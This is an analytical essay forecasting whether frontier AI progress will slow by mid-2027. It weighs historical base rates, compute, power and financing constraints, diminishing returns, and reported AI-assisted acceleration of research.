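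Some technologies have stopped improving after a period of fast progress. Lasers helped raise the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years. The airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until 1956 and by about 129 miles per hour each year afterwards, but it has not risen since 1976.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts jumps in progress, not plateaus. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivers at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them, and at least one of more than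 100 years in 15.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They also exclude slowdowns by definition, so they can't provide a base rate for slowdowns. But jumps can cause plateaus. In 1963, a television mast in North Dakota raised the record for the tallest structure by 20 years' worth of progress, and a 46-year plateau began that year. The same effect, on a smaller scale, may partly explain GPT-4's long lead.

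Computer chips provide two better-documented slowdowns. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing the power used per square millimetre, a pattern called Dennard scaling. It broke down in the mid-2000s, and clock speeds levelled off at three to four gigahertz. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz processor in October 2004, which gave people who followed clock speeds a clear early signal. But transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A question about whether progress would slow would therefore have resolved Yes if it measured clock speed and No if it measured transistor counts.

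Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, slowed more gradually. In 2015, Intel's chief executive said the company's doubling time was closer to two and a half years. Over 208 days, that change reduces growth from 22% to 17%, which would be very hard to see when a company releases only one or two designs a year. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress near a ceiling should decline steadily rather than stop suddenly. If AI follows that pattern, a seven-month question will usually miss the start of the slowdown.

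### Turning the counts into probabilities

Laplace's rule converts any of these counts into a probability. If an event happened in *s* of *n* past periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

P = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before we see the record, every value of the underlying chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. There are seven complete years from 2019, a common starting date for the era of large language models, through 2025. If none contained a slowdown, the rule gives a yearly chance of 1/9, or 11.1%, which the hazard formula converts to 6.5% for the window. If the 352 days without a new record count as one slowdown, the yearly chance doubles to 2/9 and the chance for the window rises to 13.3%.

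The table applies the same method to other classes. For the winters, it leaves out years when a winter was already under way, because a new one could not begin then. The last three rows use half-year gains on the ECI.

| Cases counted | Events | Chance per year | Chance from 4 December to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years outside a winter, 1956–2025, two winters | 2 in 51 | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| The same, without the 1970s winter | 1 in 57 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
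| Years of progress in 11 technologies | 18 in 460 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Years 2012–2025, no slowdown | 0 in 14 | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Years 2019–2025, no slowdown | 0 in 7 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| Years 2019–2025, GPT-4's long lead counts | 1 in 7 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Half-years from July 2024, gain below 3.5 points | 0 in 4 | 30.6% | 18.8% |
| Half-years from July 2024, gain below 5 points | 1 in 4 | 55.6% | 37.0% |
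| Half-years from July 2023, gain below 5 points | 3 in 6 | 75.0% | 54.6% |

The chance of a slowdown nearly halves if the record starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin, instead of 2019. Raising the threshold from 3.5 points to 5 nearly doubles the chance. The choice of class changes it even more, partly because the classes describe different events. The top rows cover a collapse in funding or a plateau lasting years, while the bottom rows cover a few slow months on one index.

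With so few cases, even the unit of counting changes the answer. The two years from July 2024 to June 2026 contain no half-year gain below 3.5 points. Laplace's rule gives a 15% chance of a slowdown in the window if this period is counted as two years, 19% if it is counted as four half-years, and 24% if it is counted as 24 months. The data are the same each time, but the rule always adds two imaginary periods, so counting in years adds two years of imaginary data while counting in months adds only two months.

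*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a method that avoids choosing a unit. Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands, assumes that a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted *T* years has this chance of ending within the next *t* years:

P = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

If a trend has lasted seven years (*T*), the chance that it ends within the next two (*t*) is 22%. The chance that it ends within the 208-day window is 7.5%, close to the 6.5% from Laplace's rule. These figures depend on the start date chosen. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance for the 208-day window is 20%. A trend can also end by getting steeper, as Epoch's did in 2024, so the chance of a slowdown should be lower than these figures.

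### The objection that AI has no precedent

Many people doubt that any of these classes fits, because the resources going into AI are growing so quickly. Senator cites an estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion at the height of the expert systems boom. Revenue has also grown unusually fast. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, software companies' growth rates usually level off within a year or two of finding a market, but Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800% in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026.

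The objection is a good reason to distrust the 3.3% from the AI winters. In the 1980s, a few decisions at DARPA and the failure of some small hardware companies could take away much of the field's support. Today's developers have far more money, and they have paying customers. However, rapid growth in resources does not clearly make a slowdown less likely. If progress depends on spending that multiplies every few years, it could slow as soon as spending stops accelerating, even if spending is still growing. Someone who rejects every precedent still needs a number. The revenue post calls the situation "flying blind" but still assumes that growth rates will slow.

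A base rate is therefore best used as a starting point and adjusted for specific evidence. The adjustment is easiest in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 6.5% corresponds to odds of 0.07. If a piece of news is twice as likely to appear if progress is about to slow as if it isn't, the odds double to 0.14 and the probability rises to 12.2%. If the news is half as likely, the probability falls to 3.4%. Forecasters who use this method have to state how strong they think the evidence is, though they can still disagree about it.

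AI Impacts lists possible causes of past plateaus, including physical limits, perfected designs, changes in costs, research effort moving elsewhere, and regulation. Several of the plateaus overlap with the Second World War, when research priorities changed abruptly. A forecaster who sees one of these causes in AI should put the chance of a slowdown above the base rate, by an amount that depends on how soon the cause could affect released models.

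The seven-year counts are probably the best starting points for estimating the chance of a real slowdown, because they cover the same technology over a reasonably long period. The half-year counts include false alarms, such as the slow first half of 2025, though they look closer to the question being forecast. Using them to estimate the chance of a real slowdown and then adding false alarms would count the same noise twice.

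With the detection and false-alarm rates from the earlier example (40% and 5%), a 6.5% chance of a real slowdown gives a 7% chance that the question resolves Yes, and a 13.3% chance gives 10%. If the false-alarm rate is 15%, because the window opens soon after an unusually good model, the results are 17% and 18%, so whether GPT-4's long lead counts as a slowdown hardly affects the forecast.

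## Compute, power and investment as causes of a slowdown

A shortage of computing power, or compute, could slow frontier AI progress, because developers have improved their models largely by training them with more of it. The shortage could come from a lack of chips, electricity, buildings or money. In most cases, though, it would take more than 208 days to affect the models that companies release.

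### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and effective compute combines the two:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, but a common estimate is that it triples each year. If compute grows 5× and efficiency 3×, effective compute, which is their product, grows 15× a year.

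If growth in training compute halved from 5× to 2.5× a year, effective compute would grow 7.5× a year instead of 15×. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, which would fall by only about 26%, from 2.71 (ln 15) to 2.01 (ln 7.5).

On the ECI, a rate of 15 points a year would fall to about 11, and the gain from 4 December to 30 June from 8.5 points to 6.4. A slowdown question with a five-point threshold would still resolve No. Even if training compute stopped growing, algorithmic improvements alone would sustain about 41% of the old rate.

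### Why algorithms would slow too

The 26% figure assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year whatever happens to compute. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and large experiments need many chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. It has two equations:

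*H* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *X*^λ

Here *H* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *X* is the compute used for experiments. *F* is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster.

Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to *X*^λ / *A*^β. That rate is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

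growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *X*

where growth means the logarithmic rate. If training and experiments each get a fixed share of a company's compute, halving the growth of the total halves the growth of both *C* and *A*. The time horizon then grows half as fast, provided that each doubling of effective compute multiplies it by the same factor.

The 26% and 50% figures differ partly because they define halved growth differently. Halving the logarithmic rate reduces fivefold growth to 2.24×, slightly below 2.5×, and this lower rate would slow progress by 30% if algorithms kept improving at their old pace. The rest of the difference comes from slower algorithmic progress, which takes some months to set in, so the loss at the start of a compute slowdown should be closer to 30% than to 50%. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, the long-run loss shrank only to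 about 45%.

The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with similar algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers did not consider this decisive. Historical data cannot settle the question either, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which leaves no evidence of how time horizons respond when compute growth changes.

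One forecast of the delays uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute. It predicts that a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. For the same tasks at 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years. If the levelling off in the test data is real, the delays would be longer.

These are large effects, but the projected compute keeps growing at about its usual rate until around 2028. A forecaster could accept the whole model and still expect no slowdown from this cause by June 2027. The model also excludes the scenario where AI systems speed up research so much that compute no longer limits it.

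### How fast capacity is growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, found that their performance doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, while hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion.

Growth at the largest sites then became even faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to set a record in July, with capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It expected no site to pass that until October 2027, when a Google data centre should reach 2.0 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would more than quadruple in those 15 months.

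The gap between records covers the entire forecasting window, but it is not a strong reason to expect a slowdown, because companies have many data centres. The same projections show seven other sites adding about 1.6 million H100 equivalents between 4 December and 30 June, more than the whole of Colossus 2.

They also show about 6.5 million coming online in the 208 days before the window. Part of the drop from 6.5 million to 1.6 million arises because Epoch can project only the sites it already tracks. Its database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 6.5 million matters more for a question that closes in June, because chips must run for months before they can contribute to a finished model.

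The chips already in place can support many large training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch projected that the site's capacity would double by June 2026. Frontier developers could also take over compute from other users. Most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

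A company can also devote more of its compute to training. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's total compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It argued that training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers used a larger share of their compute for training. That share would have to rise about 2.3-fold each year. If it started at 10%, it would reach 23% after one year and 52% after two, and it would pass 100% before the end of the third.

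This source of growth could therefore run out in 2026 or 2027, possibly during the window. Even before then, moving chips to training leaves fewer for experiments. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about the value of experiments, a company that tries to keep training compute on trend this way will lose some algorithmic progress.

### Chips, memory, power and construction time

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and the manufacturer TSMC joins them in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The bottleneck eased in the first half of 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

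Memory may now be the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. The rise could reflect higher prices or more memory on each chip, so it does not prove a shortage. But Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of the type of memory these chips use in 2025. They cannot get much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth has to come from new production.

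Electricity for a data centre takes longer to arrange than the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an industry estimate that, in most of the United States, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years. Some companies have moved much faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Quartz (2026) reported a 12-month target for taking Colossus 2 to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant.

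Quartz also reported that five gigawatt-scale sites were due in 2026. By early November, only one had passed a gigawatt of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene had 824. These figures leave out cooling and other equipment, which may explain some of the shortfall.

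Few countries could host much of this growth. Thirty gigawatts would be around a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The industry therefore depends heavily on grid connections in the United States and on whether individual states limit new data centres.

The lead-time analysis from Epoch AI puts these obstacles in order of scale:

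| Step | Size of investment | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

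Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. Investors don't want to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they fund one step, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. As each step takes longer, growth slows even if nobody loses faith in AI. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would be completed around 2035, not around 2030 as the trend implies.

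The argument is plausible for the long run, but investors have not waited as long as it assumes. In the year after it appeared, the largest technology companies sharply increased their spending, well before they could tell whether the previous round of data centres would pay off. Epoch acknowledged that companies might shorten lead times, and thought each tenfold increase might add only four months.

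### The money behind the chips

A typical data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that together they spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, compared with at least $640 billion planned in January.

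In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. It blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut is a sign of physical delays. A forecaster who looks only at total spending could easily mistake it for a sign of weaker demand.

The companies can no longer pay for all this spending out of current income. The table below combines Fitzgerald's guidance figures with third-quarter results from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays reporting from the *Financial Times*. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and capital spending.

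| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. They now depend more on investors, who have become nervous. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting these results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. The four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

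Nobody has announced spending cuts, however. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, spending would grow by about 60%, slower than the recent 84% but still very fast. Amazon expects to spend well above its 2026 figure, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), and its cloud business has $578 billion of unfilled orders. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. The orders and revenue growth are signs of real demand, though some of the orders come from AI developers that rely on investors.

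Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November tested whether investors would still invest in AI during a poor period for technology shares. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned price range, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the listing raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale.

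Anthropic's stock market listing makes a cash shortage unlikely during the forecast window. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity, but only about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The remaining $825 billion is about ten times its annualised revenue of $81 billion, so its ability to meet the later commitments depends on continued growth. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

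The companies that supply Anthropic's computing capacity may be more fragile than Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of them rely on outside financing, and that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if that financing fails (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). OpenAI is also more exposed than Anthropic to a loss of funding, because it has not yet gone public and was still seeking commitments from investors in October.

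Assessments differ on how much financing constrains AI growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital as the primary bottleneck. These views are compatible because a leading developer with fast-growing revenue can raise money more easily than smaller cloud companies, which must finance buildings and chips before customers pay for them. If lenders withdrew, the smaller companies would probably be the first to cut back.

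### From a spending cut to a weaker model

A fall in investment would show up in share prices within hours and in new financing within weeks. Companies would then postpone data centres they had not yet started, and might later reduce chip orders. They would have little reason to switch off chips they had already paid for, because running a chip costs much less than buying it. Capacity would therefore keep growing for some time as earlier orders arrived.

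Released models lag further behind. New chips have to arrive and start working, and a developer then needs months for pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety tests. Combining these steps with Epoch's lead times gives rough dates for different shocks:

| Shock on 4 December 2026 | What changes first | First weaker models | Visible by 30 June 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors stop funding new data centres | Sites due in 2028 | 2028 or later | No |
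| Companies cancel new chip orders | Deliveries from mid-2027 | Around the end of 2027 | No |
| Sites due in early 2027 open several months late | Training runs planned for those sites | Second half of 2027 | Unlikely |
| Developers move chips from research to customers | Experiments and reinforcement learning, within weeks | Spring 2027 | Possibly |

The size of the loss depends on how much of the window remains once the shock has reached released models. If *r* is the normal gain per day, *s* is the share of progress that the shock removes, *w* is the length of the window and *L* is the lag in days, then

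lost points = *r* × *s* × (*w* − *L*)

In an extreme case, training compute stops growing on 4 December while algorithms keep improving at 3× a year, which removes 59% of normal progress. If the slowdown takes 180 days to reach the ECI, it affects only the last 28 days of the window, and the index is about 0.7 points lower on 30 June than it would otherwise have been. With a lag of 90 days, it is 2.9 points lower. The 0.7-point loss is smaller than some revisions of the index, and both losses are smaller than the 4.3 points that would be lost if the overall rate of progress halved.

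The fastest route to a visible slowdown is a change in how companies use the chips they have. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, brings in revenue immediately, whereas research does so only later. A developer that was short of cash or facing strong demand could move chips from research to inference within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic had too little capacity for its customers, who faced usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

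If a developer halves its training compute in this way, and effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, it loses 93 days of progress (365 × ln 2 / ln 15), or about 3.8 points on the ECI. That is nearly as much as the loss from a halved rate over the whole window. But the full loss applies only to a model trained entirely on the smaller budget. A model that has already finished pretraining would lose much less. Rivals would also have to make similar cuts.

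A financial crash could even help the strongest developers for a while. If weaker companies gave up data centres or chips, a company with plenty of cash might get them cheaply. This advantage would fade as chipmakers cut production, but the cuts would take more than seven months to matter.

A forecaster who fears a crash before June should therefore raise the probability of a slowdown by less than the probability of the crash. If a funding collapse has a 15% chance in the window, and one in ten such collapses would slow progress in released models by 30 June, the risk of a collapse adds 1.5 percentage points to the probability of a slowdown. That is small compared with the gap between the two seven-year base rates, 6.5% and 13.3%. A bet on an AI market crash could likewise pay out long before any measure of capability changed.

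### Toby Ord's slowdown and Epoch's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow even with continued investment and chip supply, because he thinks developers will gain less from each increase in compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He wrote that scaling might matter about half as much as before.

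Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Reinforcement learning was also cheap at first because it used far less compute than pretraining. Ord estimated in February 2026 that its compute could grow about tenfold before matching that of pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Further growth would then be as expensive as growth in pretraining.

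He also used a chart that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate the returns to more compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. The price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5–10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to reach 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token is higher, so the cost fell by less, to about a third in eight months. A task that costs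 $50,000 when an AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

Epoch also regards the 10,000-fold estimate as weak. Ord had to read it from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods could have raised the returns since then. One study found that an improved method more than doubled the slope of the curve, although with much less compute than o1 or o3 used.

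The second objection is more relevant to a slowdown at the frontier. Last year's capabilities get cheaper, but a new record usually comes from an expensive new model. If each new record required much more inference than the last, the frontier could slow while older capabilities became almost free. But if reinforcement learning has become more efficient, the frontier can keep advancing. Ord and Epoch both lacked good data on this because companies publish little about how they train their models.

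Ord's view has little support from the 2026 record so far. He expected only a small slowdown that year, and the best ECI score was above its trend in November. But he also warned that benchmarks might miss the problem, because developers can pay for more inference and train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. This warning makes his prediction hard to refute with the ECI, but it also makes the prediction a weaker reason to expect a Yes on a question that uses the index.

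Hardware could also delay any slowdown past June. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that developers already have enough compute to train much larger models but have lacked suitable chips to serve them cheaply. Google and Anthropic were due to get such chips in 2026, so the commenter expected the next increase in scale in late 2026 or early 2027. The increase after that would need hardware that may not be common until late 2028 or 2029. This is one commenter's forecast, but if it is right, progress in the window could be unusually fast and a slowdown more likely afterwards.

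Even if Ord is right about 2027, the effect by 30 June could be modest. Suppose the contribution of training compute halves on 1 January and released models reflect the change immediately. Progress would then be 30% slower for the remaining 181 days, and the ECI would gain 6.3 points over the window instead of 8.5. Under a five-point threshold, the question would resolve No.

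## Diminishing returns and AI-automated research

Frontier progress could also speed up or slow down while compute keeps growing as planned. Better training methods may become harder to find, which would slow progress, or AI models may take over enough of the research to speed it up. Both effects are probably at work already, and they move published scores in opposite directions.

### Why further improvements may cost more

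Researchers in most fields have to keep increasing their effort to sustain a steady rate of improvement, because they tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this effect in AI with a ratio of two logarithmic growth rates:

return to research = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort

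Research effort here includes staff, compute for experiments and AI agents. The economists roughly estimate that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which gives a return of 1. If so, developers have kept their algorithms improving steadily only by tripling their research effort each year.

Suppose research effort stopped growing on 4 December, and the pace of discovery is proportional to effort. With a return of 1, efficiency would rise by a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed percentage. By 30 June, its growth rate would be almost 40% lower. At the end of the window, the ECI would be only about 0.8 points lower than if effort had kept growing, because algorithms would still improve and training compute would still grow.

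Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the one before. Rapidly growing budgets can offset such rising costs for years.

Training data could also run short. Pretraining works best when developers increase data along with compute, and the supply of good text is limited. How much this matters depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so better algorithms would relieve the shortage. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it is better data, such as carefully filtered text for pretraining and expensive new material for later stages. In that case, algorithmic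 progress would slow once developers ran out of ways to improve the data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost, but that companies can keep producing material for the later stages, partly with AI. Hardly any figures on developers' data spending are public, so outsiders cannot tell how close a limit is.

The returns to reinforcement learning are just as hard to observe. Researchers have published formulas that predict how much pretraining improves with more compute and data, but the equivalent formulas for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so Ord had to estimate the returns from one OpenAI chart. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are tasks whose results can be checked, and developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones. Better environments could sustain gains for a while even if extra compute achieves less.

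The best recent evidence on these limits comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. If such a finding is one and a half times as likely when no slowdown is coming as when one is, it lowers a 13.3% chance of a slowdown to 9.3%, and a 6.5% chance to 4.4%.

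### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5× to 10× a year, partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually measure how much capability improved, remove the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore makes the estimate wrong too, and reliable figures have been scarce since 2024. For example, if effective compute grew 15-fold in a year and training compute grew fivefold, algorithms contributed 3×, but if training compute grew only 2.5-fold, they contributed 6×.

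The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected also cover different parts of model development. Some measure how much less compute pretraining needs to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Others cover all of development, including reinforcement learning, and should be higher when developers are making rapid gains in the later stages. The table shows what each estimate implies if training compute grows fivefold a year. The last column assumes that the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves on 4 December and that released models reflect the change immediately.

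| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Share of total progress | ECI points lost by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining of small models | 20% | 0.9 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining at frontier scale | 36% | 1.6 |
| 3× | Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 41% | 1.7 |
| 3.5× | Whole process, 2025 estimate | 44% | 1.9 |
| 10× | Whole process, 2026 estimate | 59% | 2.5 |

Even the highest estimate gives a loss of 2.5 points, well below the 4.3 points that the index would lose if the overall rate halved. If the change takes 90 days to reach released models, the loss in the middle row falls from 1.7 points to 1.0. Diminishing returns also tend to build gradually, so assuming a sudden halving is pessimistic. Diminishing returns alone are unlikely to produce a visible slowdown by June.

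### What companies report about AI-assisted research

Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the company, up from less than 5% before it previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of Anthropic staff. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview model's decision was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

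OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases. All these claims come from the companies, and most of the figures measure AI use, which can rise without research going much faster.

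Code output is a particularly poor guide. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. A comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR makes this point. An eightfold rise in code output therefore suggests that much of the new code is less valuable than the old, perhaps because engineers now test ideas they would once have skipped.

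Staff surveys are meant to measure productivity more directly. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated their productivity gain from Claude at about 4×, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4–2×. People may be poor judges of their own productivity. A 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive, though the tools have improved much since then. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

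### What outsiders have found

Independent tests of AI research have so far given less impressive results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a speed-up of about 4%. The Decoder reported that AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

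*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to reach the high ones. If that is right, each new generation of agents gives a burst of easy improvements that soon runs out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics where models have advanced very quickly, because persistence brings results when there are many easy improvements to find.

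Before November, many observers expected AI to speed up research only a little. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3× this year. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5× with Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7× with Claude Haiku 5.5.

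METR's November estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's rate of progress is 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8×. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded those informal polls as very weak evidence. If the polls were accurate, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity less than doubled the company's rate of progress, by METR's central estimate.

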